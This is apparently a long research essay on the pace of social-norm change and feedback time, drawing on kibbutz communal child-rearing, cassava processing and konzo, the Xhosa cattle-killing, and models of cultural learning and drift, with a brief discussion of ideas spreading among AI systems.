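It was close to certain that the slave trade was wrong, and the open questions mostly concerned the planters' profits. The possible harm from abolition was smaller than the harm the trade was already doing, and could mostly be made up for with money. A new norm for bringing up every child in a country could differ in both respects, since few people could be confident of its effects and nobody could compensate the children afterwards. So the distinction between ending a wrong and introducing an untried replacement holds as a matter of degree, even though nearly every reform does both.

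Reformers can also overestimate what they know. American temperance campaigners saw alcohol as a proven evil with victims in every town, and they had good evidence of its harm. In 1919 they won a constitutional ban on the trade in alcohol, but a nationwide ban was untested. An illegal market followed, and the country repealed the ban in 1933.

The calculation also assumes that waiting will show whether a reform works, but this is true only if somebody tries the reform in the meantime. Letting the slave trade continue taught the Lords nothing about how the West Indian economy would function without it. Antigua's immediate emancipation in 1834 gave the other islands a working example within months, and they freed their own apprentices in 1838.

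## Collective child-rearing on the kibbutz

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues in general for trials like the one in Antigua. In the chapter *Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being*, he says that a society benefits from different opinions because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths. For the same reason, he thinks there should be "different experiments of living", provided they do not injure others.

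In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) reconstructs what such an experiment could prove, using Mill's own life as her main example. Mill's father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ only in quantity, and trained him to work for social reform. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for happened at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a depression. Reading Wordsworth's poems helped him recover. Mill had lived by Bentham's theory, and Anderson treats the episode as a test that the theory failed, because it could explain neither his crisis nor his recovery. Mill's later view that some pleasures are higher in kind than others could explain both.

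On this account, the evidence about a way of life is how people feel and judge while living it, including their crises and whether their ideals help them understand those crises. Nobody can collect this evidence in advance, because people do not know how they will respond to a life until they lead it. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) calls this idea of an experiment "first-person-ish". Mill's test took twenty years, and his father had begun it.

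Any experiment in child-rearing affects children who did not choose it. Mill wanted people to be free to experiment in matters that do not primarily concern others, but how parents raise a child concerns the child most of all. Adults who joined a kibbutz, a cooperative farming community in what is now Israel, chose an unusual way of life for their children as well as themselves. For some seventy years, most kibbutz children slept in communal houses away from their parents. Hillig (2003) writes that researchers consider kibbutz education the most thoroughly studied educational system in the world.

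### The children's houses

Young Jews from Eastern Europe founded the first kibbutzim around 1910. They wanted to build a society of equals who owned everything in common and to escape families in which wives depended on husbands and fathers had absolute authority. Communal child care began before 1914 at Deganyah, where, according to Fogiel-Bijaoui, Miriam Baratz and other mothers refused to give up their work.

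Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) review the system's history in *"Children of the Dream" Revisited*. Its founders hoped that communal upbringing would free women to work as men did, make fathers more nurturing and teach children to share. They also had a practical reason for housing children together. On some early kibbutzim the children lived in the only brick building and never went hungry, while the adults slept in tents and rationed their own food. Kibbutz educators later drew on psychoanalysis to argue that sleeping away from their parents spared children from seeing them have sex and from the conflicts of the Oedipus complex.

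Children lived with others of their own age in a house with bedrooms, a dining area and a playroom. A caregiver, or *metapelet*, fed, bathed and toilet-trained them. They spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents. At night, two women watched over all the children under twelve on the kibbutz, making rounds and listening through intercoms, and a new pair took over each week.

Many cultures share the care of small children, but a survey of 183 societies found none in which infants slept away from their parents. The kibbutz founders had dropped a practice common to all 183, although few people in those societies could have explained its purpose.

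### Early verdicts

The anthropologist Melford Spiro published the first well-known study in 1958. He saw small children who felt rejected by their caregivers and suffered aggression from other children, and he thought this made them withdrawn. In *The Children of the Dream* (1969), the psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim wrote that kibbutz life protected children from separation anxiety but left them emotionally flat, with less capacity for intimacy and individual achievement. Both nevertheless concluded that the children grew into capable adults. Critics objected that such early accounts often relied on small samples without control groups, and some on second-hand reports.

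The psychologist Albert Rabin compared kibbutz children with children from villages that were only partly communal. The kibbutz infants lagged in social and verbal development, but the lag had disappeared by the age of ten. When Rabin and a colleague interviewed the same people twenty years later, the two groups were similar in education, achievement and marriage, though those from the kibbutz seemed somewhat less able to form intimate friendships. Other researchers found no lag in a larger sample of infants, perhaps because care had improved since Rabin's study in the 1950s.

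A parent who read this research in 1970 could reasonably have concluded that communal upbringing did little lasting harm. The measures available then were better at detecting slow speech or delinquency than at detecting whether a baby felt safe.

### The attachment study

In the 1970s, psychologists gained a standard test of a baby's attachment to its mother, the Strange Situation. The mother twice leaves her baby for three minutes in an unfamiliar setting, and observers record how the baby behaves when she returns. A securely attached baby may be upset but calms down with her. An ambivalent one seeks contact and resists it at the same time. In a first study using this test, 59% of 85 kibbutz infants were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 75% of 36 infants in city day care. Since both groups spent their days with caregivers, the researchers suspected that sleeping arrangements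 explained the difference.

Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, tested this suspicion by comparing 23 infants from kibbutzim where children still slept in communal houses with 25 from kibbutzim where infants spent the day in similar houses but slept at home. The infants were between 14 and 22 months old. The researchers could not assign them to sleeping arrangements at random, so they checked whether the groups differed in other ways. They found no significant differences in the infants' temperament, the mothers' separation anxiety, how mother and child played together or the quality of daytime care. The raters did not know where each infant slept.

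Forty-eight percent of the communal sleepers were securely attached, compared with 80% of the home sleepers. All the insecure infants in both groups were ambivalent. Under a newer scheme with an extra category for babies who show no consistent way of coping, the secure shares fell to 26% and 60%, but the gap stayed about the same.

Sagi and colleagues attribute the gap to inconsistent care. Mothers responded to the babies in the communal group during the day, but when the babies cried at night, about ten times a week, either a woman they hardly knew came or nobody did. The explanation fits the results well, but the study had only 48 infants, and a standard calculation puts the true gap anywhere between about 6 and 58 percentage points. The kibbutzim that had moved children home may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, since parents and caregivers there tended to be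 more permissive.

The result's importance for later life is even less certain. When researchers retested most of the children from the first study at age five, those who had been securely attached to their caregiver were more independent and empathetic. Attachment to the mother predicted none of the outcomes they measured. A 1984 review likewise found that children from the two sleeping arrangements were similar in behaviour problems, social adjustment and self-image.

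### Who ended communal sleeping

By the time the attachment study appeared, only 3 of about 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping. All the kibbutzim in the study that practiced it had voted to give it up between eight months and two years after the observations ended. The best evidence about the practice therefore came too late to influence most of the decisions, although earlier psychological research had led kibbutzim to allow parents more time with their babies.

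*Discontent from Within*, a study of kibbutz children's literature, finds frustration with communal upbringing in books that the movement's own presses published in the 1940s and 1950s. Members openly doubted communal sleeping by the 1950s, and a few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home. Women led the campaign for change, which gained strength in the 1960s and 1970s.

In *Bringing the Children Home*, Nancy Peled, who joined Kibbutz Hazorea in 1979 and later interviewed ten mothers there, describes what some mothers felt. In earlier years, her sister-in-law stood crying outside the baby house while her son cried from hunger, because it was not yet feeding time. Another mother was delighted when her daughter broke a leg, because the night guards could not manage a baby in a cast and the girl came home for three months. Communal sleeping at Hazorea ended abruptly during the Gulf War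 of 1991, when all the children moved in with their parents, and one woman called the war "a blessing in disguise".

Several other explanations also fit. As the kibbutzim grew richer, they could build larger family homes, and the original argument about brick walls and food no longer applied. The younger generation believed less in the collective, and in 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported that many wanted more personal freedom and a more traditional family life. Women had also found that the system did not deliver the equality it promised. They still did nearly all the child care, now as a job, and Aviezer and colleagues suggest that frustration with their work led many to focus on motherhood instead.

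The economic crisis that hit the kibbutzim in the 1980s explains less of the change. The campaign was already under way, and many kibbutzim went further into debt to enlarge their houses so that children could move home. The Christian Science Monitor's *Zionist Dream of Kibbutz Fades in 1990s Lifestyle* points to the worldwide decline of socialism after the Cold War, which also came too late to have started the change. The crisis and the decline of socialism may both have weakened the last defenders of collective child-rearing.

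Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002), in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, go further and argue that communal sleeping was "predestined" to end because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children. That claim is made with hindsight, and it has to be reconciled with the practice's survival for about seventy years. It is more plausible that a steady discomfort, strongest among mothers, ended the practice once poverty and ideology no longer kept people from acting on it.

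Baram, on the Lebanese border, was the last kibbutz where children slept apart from their parents, and it may have given up the practice to conform with the others. After two years of growing pressure, mainly from young mothers, its members voted 134 to 27 to let the children sleep at home, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents*. The 80 children moved more than a year later, partly because the houses had to be enlarged first, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. One member told The Independent, "We changed because we were the last one left," and insisted that the system had not failed.

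### Seventy years in three measures

Communal sleeping took almost no time to spread within a kibbutz, because anyone who joined accepted its way of raising children. It never came close to being the majority practice in Israel, where kibbutz members were about 3% of the population in the 1990s.

Feedback time varied with the effect. A mother who heard her son cry through a wall knew within days how the rule hurt her. Insecure attachment shows by about eighteen months, but for the system's first half-century there was no agreed way to detect it. The first children to grow up in the system reached adulthood in the 1930s and 1940s, and members were openly expressing doubts by the 1950s. That suggests a feedback time of roughly thirty years for the effects on whole lives.

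Some effects took even longer to recognise. The therapist Ofrit Shapira Berman, who spent her early childhood on a kibbutz, remembers the days as beautiful and the nights as "almost pure terror". She began to understand some of the long-term effects only after her own psychoanalysis and her work with patients who had grown up the same way.

Correction then took about forty years, from the doubts of the 1950s to the early 1990s. A single kibbutz could act much faster once its members had decided, as Baram did. The slow part was forming a majority that wanted change, and members who were unhappy enough to leave could no longer vote for it.

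### Fernández: learning from other people's lives

The economist Raquel Fernández modelled this kind of slow judgement in *Cultural Change as Learning* (2013), which deals with how most Americans came to accept married women's employment. About 2% of married women in the United States worked for pay in 1880, and over 70% did in 2000. In 1936 fewer than 20% of Americans approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, and by 1998 fewer than 20% disapproved.

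In her model, women do not know the long-run payoff of paid work, which includes its effects on their marriage and children. It may be good or bad. Each woman has a little private information about it, and she also sees, imperfectly, how many women in the previous generation worked. That number is informative because those women had private information too, and more of them would have chosen to work if the payoff was good. People then update their belief by Bayes' rule:

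new log odds = old log odds + *D* × (*y* − *m*) / *σ*²

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the payoff is good to the probability that it is bad. *D* is the difference between the share of women who would work if the payoff were good and the share who would work if it were bad, and *m* is the midpoint between those two shares. *y* is the share that people observe, and *σ* measures the noise, which is everything else that changes the share or makes it harder to observe accurately.

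In an invented example, the payoff is good, *σ* is 5 percentage points, and people observe exactly the share they should expect if the payoff is good.

| Share working if the payoff is good | Share working if it is bad | Belief that it is good | Belief one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 20% | 20.3% |
| 54% | 46% | 50% | 78% |
| 98% | 97% | 95% | 95.1% |

In the middle row, *D* is 8 and the observed share is 4 points above the midpoint, so the log odds rise by 8 × 4 / 25, or 1.28. The odds go from even to 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. In the top row, hardly any women work whether the payoff is good or bad, so people learn almost nothing from the number who do. Belief therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly, and slowly again near the end. Higher wages can speed up the early stage because they draw more women into work whatever they believe, which gives the next generation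 more to learn from. When Fernández fitted the model to American data, this effect was important in several decades.

Alessandra Fogli and Laura Veldkamp model a more direct form of learning in *Nature or Nurture?* (2011), where women judge how a mother's job affects her children by looking at families nearby. When few mothers work, women have few examples to learn from, so participation again rises slowly before it speeds up.

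Both models reproduce the century-long S-curve, but many other models would too. The curve in this report's opening example has the same shape and involves no learning. Contraception, household appliances and the growth of office work also made paid work more attractive over the same period. The models show only that learning could have taken a century, even among people who reasoned perfectly.

In Fernández's version, women learn from how many others have made a choice, which works because those others had some information about it. This kind of learning could mislead people if a norm spread within a few years. Early adopters would have chosen before anyone knew the long-run results, and later adopters could mistake the number of earlier ones for evidence about those results.

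### What can shorten a trial

Under the updating rule, if the noise in the example fell from 5 points to half a point, the same observation in the top row would raise belief from 20% to 65% in one generation. Better measurement could thus replace many generations of guesswork. But each generation would last as long as before, because the women would still have to live through the consequences of their choice.

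Running more trials in parallel also helps. If Sagi and colleagues had observed 4,800 infants instead of 48, their margin of error would have shrunk from about 26 percentage points to less than 3. If communities had changed their sleeping arrangements at different times, as American states did with their laws on same-sex marriage, researchers could also have separated the effect of those arrangements from other trends, though they would still have had to wait for the infants to grow up.

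Early signs are an uncertain substitute for waiting to see the later effects. Attachment to the mother, on which the two groups differed so much, didn't predict any of the outcomes the researchers tested when the children were five. Early studies also measure only the effects that people think to look for. Children who had grown up in the same group rarely married each other, apparently because they felt like siblings. A study of toddlers probably wouldn't have looked for this effect, which could only appear once the children were old enough to marry.

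Effects on the next generation take even longer to appear. When babies slept at home, the mother's way of talking about her own childhood attachments matched her baby's attachment in 76% of cases. When babies slept communally, it matched in only 40%, so communal sleeping seems to have disturbed what mothers normally pass on. Researchers could find out whether the disturbance lasts only after those babies had children of their own.

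### Judges who change during the trial

Fernández assumes that the payoff of work is fixed and that women gradually learn what it is. But a way of life can also change what people want from it, so those who have lived it longest may no longer judge it by their original standard. The kibbutz founders prized equality and toughness, and one of the women who founded Hazorea described family life as "pampering". Mothers in the 1980s cared more about being there when a child woke in the night. A defender of the old system could say that it never failed and that members merely stopped wanting what it offered.

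The evidence does not support this for communal sleeping, which did badly by the founders' standard too. *Attachment in context* (Van IJzendoorn, 1994) notes that the founders had hoped for a new type of human being, autonomous and free, but that communal sleeping tended to produce more anxious and dependent children. Women also went on doing the child care. Other parts of the system did well by both standards. Kibbutz day care was better than any other in Israel, and the children were unusually good at playing together.

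Peled found that mothers who had slept in the children's houses themselves accepted the arrangement less easily than those who joined as adults, the opposite of what she had expected. One of them remembered having "a lot of fun" there as a child but was never at ease about taking her own children to the house to sleep. Ten interviews on one kibbutz are weak evidence, and a woman who grew up at Baram told The Independent that the older children there wanted to stay in the communal houses. Still, people can evidently turn against the way they were raised.

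The objection has more force against an experiment that succeeds in changing people. Suppose communal sleeping had produced adults who felt no need for close relationships. They would have said they were content and voted to keep the practice, but most outsiders would have seen their contentment as the worst result of all. There were hints of this in several studies, which found that people raised in communal houses wanted less emotional intimacy than others did.

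Anderson's reading of Mill suggests a partial answer. Mill adopted a new standard because it explained a failure he could already recognise under the old one, since Bentham would also have counted months of misery as bad. A new standard that explains no such failure deserves more suspicion. Only people who remember the old standard or still live by it can apply this test. At Hazorea, the women who had joined as adults were such people. Some of them were content with the children's houses, while women who had grown up there were not.

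## Cassava, the Xhosa cattle-killing and the case for tradition

Defenders of tradition would have advised the kibbutz founders against separating infants from their parents at night. Such advice rests on three claims that are easy to confuse: a custom that has lasted a long time is probably useful, people cannot foresee all the effects of changing it, and if they change it in small steps, they can trace each effect to its cause.

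Edmund Burke used all three in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He distrusted each person's private stock of reason and thought people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He warned that moral causes do not always show their real effects at once, so a scheme that begins pleasantly may end badly. He thought a state had to be able to change to preserve itself, but he recommended gradualism, in which social and moral change comes in small steps and people learn from the effect of each step before taking the next.

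The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to explain how customs could contain knowledge that no individual has. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later works, he argued that people follow many rules they cannot justify or even state. In his account, groups whose rules happened to work well grew, and other groups copied them, so the surviving rules reflect many past trials. Hayek preferred rules enforced by social pressure to rules enforced by law, because someone willing to put up with disapproval can break a social rule and let others see what happens.

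Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, argued for "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He thought reformers should pick an urgent evil, make a limited change, compare the results with what they expected and correct their mistakes. If they rebuild a whole society at once, too many things change together for anyone to tell what caused what. Popper did not think a custom deserved trust just because it was old. His argument depends only on the value of small steps, so someone who thinks most traditions are bad could accept it.

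### Bitter cassava

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, gives the best-known modern example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that grows in poor soil and survives drought. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide when people eat them. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the rest to sit for two more days before baking it. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work, according to the chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*

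Henrich asks what would happen if a Tukanoan mother questioned the procedure. She might decide that it was meant to remove the bitter taste, and find that a much shorter process did this just as well. Boiling alone removes or reduces the bitterness and prevents immediate symptoms such as vomiting. Her family would seem fine, and she would have more time for her children. Years or decades later, the family would begin to develop symptoms of chronic poisoning, such as goitre and nerve damage. She would not have seen these symptoms in her neighbours, because the full procedure protects them. Henrich calls such a procedure "causally opaque", since nobody can easily work out what each step does.

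The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods for removing its cyanide, and it spread rapidly. In a passage quoted in *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Henrich writes that chronic cyanide poisoning remains a serious problem in Africa. Some African groups have developed effective methods, but these are spreading slowly. The review describes a similar case with maize. Mexicans had long soaked it in a solution made with burnt seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency. Europeans and Americans ate untreated maize for four centuries, and some three million Americans fell ill before scientists identified the missing vitamins in 1937.

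Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans need blind faith to keep up their procedure. The hard work comes in the early steps, which have the obvious benefit of making the root less bitter and preventing sudden sickness. The last step only requires waiting. Darna Dufour, who did most of the research Henrich relies on, told them that the delay gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans like. Mercier and Morin admit that Tukanoans may like the bread this way because they grew up with it.

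Even if the Tukanoans wait for the sake of taste, the bread is safe for a different reason. A cook who found a quicker way to produce the same sour flavour might see no reason to wait, and could poison her family. The case for caution requires only that people's reasons for following a practice can differ from the effects it has.

The African evidence is also more complicated than Henrich's account suggests. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) reviews research on the disease of that name, which suddenly and permanently cripples the legs, mostly in women and children in poor rural areas. Researchers link it to eating badly processed bitter cassava on a low-protein diet. Published reports include 6,788 cases up to 2009, but an unofficial estimate put the number at 100,000 in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone in 2000.

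According to Nzwalo and Cliff, people in affected areas processed cassava poorly because drought, crop failure and sometimes the sale of cassava led them to take short cuts in established methods. These communities had a working tradition but departed from it under pressure. The physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak in 1981, described a similar case in a passage from his book *Factfulness* that a reader posted in reply to Mercier and Morin. Everyone had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, he wrote, but after a terrible harvest the government was paying record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field.

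Diet matters as well. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries where people of the same ethnic group living only 5 km away had almost no konzo. These neighbours had fish or game to eat, and they probably knew much the same ways of preparing cassava. *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* also raises the possibility that the Tukanoans evolved a better ability to clear cyanide from the body. So comparing Amazonia with Africa can't show how much of the difference comes from inherited technique.

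Konzo does support Burke's doubts about reason, because fast feedback helps little if people connect the effect to the wrong cause. The disease can appear after only several weeks on a diet of poorly processed cassava, yet people struggled to identify the cause. Health workers in Mozambique first suspected a virus in 1981, and people in the Congo traditionally saw the disease as a punishment for misusing a magic object that hunters placed in their traps.

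### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about fifteen, brought the Xhosa of southern Africa what she said was a message from the ancestors. If the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, the dead would rise, bring healthy new herds and drive out the British. By early 1857 the Xhosa had killed about 400,000 cattle. The prophecy failed, and about 40,000 people starved.

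Historians emphasise how much the Xhosa had already lost. They had just fought a long war with the British that ended in 1853, and had given up much of their land over the preceding decades. Then lungsickness, a cattle disease brought by animals imported from Europe, spread through their herds. J. B. Peires, whose *The Dead Will Arise* (1989) is the standard history, argues that the disease made the prophecy believable because the existing cattle seemed tainted. He also describes how the colonial governor, Sir George Grey, used the famine to break the power of the chiefs, take land for settlers and push starving people into work in the Cape Colony.

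Lungsickness also reduced what people thought they would lose by obeying. A man who expected eight of his ten cattle to die within the year would lose only two more by killing them all. The prophecy also drew on tradition. The Xhosa had long sacrificed cattle to their ancestors, and an earlier prophet had promised that the dead would return. Inherited beliefs helped make the prophecy persuasive, so the cattle-killing is a poor example of people discarding such beliefs in favour of reason.

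The episode is better evidence for Popper's argument. The killing was irreversible, covered most of the country within a year, and could not be tried on a small scale. The prophecy required everyone to obey, so when the first promised dates passed in 1856, believers blamed those who had kept their cattle. A single village that killed its herds could not have refuted the prophecy. Believers would accept only total obedience as a test, and if that test failed, the country would have no food.

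### The limits of small steps

Popper's method would have protected the Xhosa but not Henrich's Tukanoan mother, who takes the kind of small step Popper recommends. She drops one part of the procedure, checks the result and finds nothing wrong, so she might drop another. Each step is easy to reverse, but by the time the evidence appears, she has taken several and her family is ill. Small steps let people trace an effect to its cause only if they wait long enough between steps for the effects to appear. For a norm about children, this could mean one step every twenty years.

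Some changes also work only if many people make them together. A cautious reformer who tried natural feet in a single Chinese family might have concluded that the reform had failed, because the daughter could not find a husband. The pledge societies ran a larger trial, but it still covered only a small part of the country, and members could have gone back to binding their younger daughters' feet. So a trial must sometimes be large to be informative, but it can still exclude some people and be reversible.

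### Kulveit's filter

Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how people could gradually lose influence to AI, draws a different lesson from the cattle-killing. No one today believes Nongqawuse's prophecy, and he thinks this is because ideas have until now needed living people to remember them and pass them on. A belief that destroys the community holding it also destroys its own means of spreading, so the beliefs people inherit have been filtered in this way. Many surviving ideologies are still harmful, but Kulveit thinks the worst of them tend to direct the harm at outsiders.

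He compares this to the limit on how deadly an infectious disease can become. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly. But that limit disappears when a virus lives mainly in one species and occasionally infects another, since it doesn't depend on the second species to survive. Kulveit argues that culture could escape its limit in a similar way. If AI systems produce ideas and pass them to one another, an idea could spread among them however badly it affected people. He thinks mass self-destruction is less likely than beliefs that persuade people to devote their resources to spreading those beliefs.

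His example of the process is harmless so far. In May 2024 Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea taken from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited her article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. Cooks probably would not have passed this recipe on to one another.

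The Xhosa survived the cattle-killing and now number more than nine million, contrary to Kulveit's claim that the belief died with the community it destroyed. The belief lost its hold because the survivors could see that the dead had not risen on the promised day. Evidence can still filter ideas that AI systems produce, as long as people can observe what the ideas do and remain free to reject them. Some critics add that people will still be the main audience for culture and will have most of the money to pay for it.

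Kulveit answers that wealth and votes offer little protection, because culture shapes what people want to do with them. If the Xhosa had voted, he writes, they would have voted to kill the cattle. This is a good reply to anyone who expects people's purchasing power to protect them. It is weaker against the point about evidence, since the Xhosa did eventually learn from the result, though they suffered terribly.

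The filter has also always let slow harms through. Chinese elixirs of immortality contained poisons, and people took them for centuries. A belief that harms its holders only after forty years has far more time to spread than one that kills them within a year. Moving culture to AI systems would therefore mainly remove protection against quick disasters. The argument about speed concerns norms with a long feedback time, and survival alone never gave people much protection against those.

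### How much survival proves

A simple calculation shows when a custom's age is good evidence of its usefulness. Let *u* be the chance that a society loses a useful custom in any one generation, and *h* the chance that a harmful custom disappears, either because people drop it or because the society fails. After *n* generations,

odds that a surviving custom is useful = starting odds × ((1 − *u*) / (1 − *h*))^*n*.

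Suppose useful and harmful customs are equally common at the start, *u* is 5% and *h* is 15%. These numbers are invented.

| Generations the custom has lasted | Probability that it is useful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 30 | 97% |

A custom's age is strong evidence that it is useful, provided that harmful customs disappear faster than useful ones. Footbinding lasted nearly a thousand years, or more than thirty generations, so the calculation would give it a better than 97% chance of being useful. The calculation fails here because footbinding hurt girls without making their families or villages much more likely to die out or abandon it. If *h* is no higher than *u*, the fraction in the formula is 1, and a thousand years of survival provide no evidence that a custom is useful.

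The University of Notre Dame essay argues that cultural evolution can favour traditions that help a group survive and reproduce without favouring those that are more moral, true or pleasant. In one of Henrich's own examples, Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that the ritual worked because the cracks were nearly random, which kept the caribou from learning the hunters' habits. The hunters might have given it up if they had understood that it could not predict anything. Even if the ritual helped them find food, its survival was not evidence that the cracks showed where to hunt.

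Whether a custom is useful also depends on whose interests count. Hayek's account relies on individuals who can break a rule and show others the result. A girl of six could not refuse to have her feet bound, and an enslaved worker who refused to work risked being whipped. Their experience was the best evidence about these practices, but other people decided whether to continue them. Slavery lasted for thousands of years and enriched the people who had the power to end it. Burke himself drafted a plan to end it gradually, so he did not think age alone justified a practice.

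Customs that burden everyone, including those in charge, pass this test more easily. Powerful families had as much to lose as anyone from badly prepared cassava, so a method that left them poisoned would probably not have lasted. But selection removes fatal customs much more reliably than unfair or wasteful ones, so a safe method could survive even if it took women a quarter of their day and a faster one would have been equally safe.

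### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson fears that modern values are changing without enough selection of any kind. In *fear change*, he argues that until a few centuries ago people mostly changed how they pursued their values, and much less the values themselves. Now both change quickly. He thinks rapid change is safe for most technology, because one firm or household can try a tool and judge it. But one person can't easily vary a norm about marriage or status, and selection can test such a norm only if whole communities that share it grow or die because of it.

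Hanson sees very little of that selection today. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a passage in which he says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and then a single global elite culture. He says cultures "hardly ever die anymore" because of health, wealth and peace. In his view, activists and contests for status now drive most of the change, and he sees no reason to expect the winners' norms to help a society last. He cites falling birth rates as the clearest sign of trouble.

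In terms of the formula, Hanson claims that *h* has fallen close to *u*, so survival has become poor evidence. Rapid change also keeps *n* small, because few present norms have lasted ten generations. He considers differences in birth rates the main remaining source of selection, and they work slowly. Suppose an insular group makes up 0.1% of a population and doubles every twenty years while everyone else's numbers stay constant. The group would take about 200 years to become half the population. A population could change its norms several times before differences in birth rates had selected for or against any of them.

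Hanson's argument depends on the extent to which selection requires communities to fail. The kibbutzim ended communal sleeping because their members came to dislike it, without having to collapse first. Massachusetts gave other states evidence about same-sex marriage within a few years. People can compare ways of life and copy the better ones, and Hanson accepts that less successful cultures have copied more successful ones. He also allows that some unknown mechanism might make activists more likely to win when their changes benefit a culture's long-term health, though he doubts it.

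His argument is stronger where nobody notices the harm. A mother who cannot go to her crying baby knows something is wrong, but a couple who have one child instead of two may be entirely content. The effect on the population appears only when millions of couples do the same, and by then they may all share one culture and have no other large group to compare themselves with.

It is less clear who drift would be a problem for. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if groups like the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, cultural evolution would be working normally. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would be lost, just as Romans who loved their culture had reason to prevent its fall. That answer is hard to reconcile with his 2012 comment, in which he treated fear of AI as a familiar dislike of descendants with different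 values. He could say that he is defending the process that selects values rather than any particular values, but then he should not object if the Amish replace liberal societies.

Hanson's forecast that a shrinking population will halt innovation within 50 to 100 years is more doubtful than his account of selection. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, doubt the forecast in an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. They think universities and scientific institutions have made innovation depend much less on population size. Hanson grants that cheap AI at human level could keep the economy growing, though this would still leave values untested.

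### Old rules in new conditions

Selection can show only that a custom suited the conditions in which people practised it. Even if those conditions seem to have gone, an old rule may still be useful if they return. Henrich describes a severe drought in Australia when only Paralji, the oldest man in one Aboriginal group, knew what to do. He had lived through the previous such drought and remembered where his elders had said to find the last waterholes. A six-year-old norm may have worked well so far, but it has not yet been tested by an event that comes once in a lifetime.

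But when conditions change permanently, an old rule can become dangerous, and keeping it while deliberating is no longer the cautious choice. A society may then have to revise its rules faster than before. When the climate changes, for example, even a family that prepares cassava exactly as its grandparents did may be poisoned. Nzwalo and Cliff note that drought can raise the amount of toxin in the roots beyond what traditional methods can remove.

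Researchers who understood the chemistry devised another procedure for cassava flour, the "wetting method", which greatly reduces the remaining cyanide. Villagers in Mozambique and Tanzania tried and accepted it. A laboratory could measure the cyanide in the flour directly, so nobody had to wait for generations of selection. Where such a measurement exists, people can safely replace an old practice much faster than Burke would have advised, but no one yet knows what to measure for most norms about family or status.

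Without measurement, people may also draw the wrong conclusion from a failure. In some konzo outbreaks, hungry families had abandoned a method that still worked and needed to return to it. In others, the method may no longer have been enough, and families would have needed a new one. A parent whose child suddenly could not walk had no way to tell which.

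## The Manus and the Crow: rapid change and its effects on people

Families in the konzo outbreaks fell ill because something was wrong with how they prepared their food or what else they ate. Another argument against rapid change is that people can adapt to only so much at once, and that more than that harms them even when there is no such fault and the new norms are better than the old ones. If that is true, a society could exhaust its members even if it chose every new norm wisely.

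### Cultural lag and future shock

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn described a milder form of the problem. He distinguished material things, such as machines and houses, from the customs, laws and beliefs people use to adjust to them. The material side usually changes first, and the rest follows after a delay he called cultural lag. American settlers had good reason to clear forests while trees were plentiful and people were few. Ogburn thought the country should have begun serious forest conservation around 1875, but it did not do so until after 1904, so he put the lag at 25 years or more.

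This kind of lag combines feedback time and correction time, because Americans first had to notice that the forests were disappearing and then had to change their policy. Ogburn wanted to shorten this lag. In his theory, the problem is that values change too slowly, which is almost the reverse of the worry about AI.

The theory also requires someone to judge which customs are out of date, and critics found this judgement subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the idea still stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing impartial. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne objects that Ogburn assumed that the parts of a culture normally fit together and that change brings progress.

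According to *Social Change*, a 1924 review of his theory, Ogburn also asked whether culture had changed so fast that it conflicted with human biology, which had stayed the same. The journalist Alvin Toffler later wrote a book about a similar question. He coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article, by analogy with the culture shock of a traveller who finds that familiar cues no longer work. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) quotes a passage from the article in which he imagines an entire society, "including its weakest, least intelligent, and most traditional members", suddenly moved into a new world and, unlike the traveller, unable to go home.

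Toffler argues in *Future Shock* (1970) that the rate of change affects people separately from its direction, and sometimes more than its direction does. His main evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who asked thousands of people in the United States and Japan how much adjustment various events require and turned the answers into points. The death of a spouse counted for 100 points, moving house for 20 and a holiday for 13. A person's score for the past year was the total for all the events they had been through, welcome or not.

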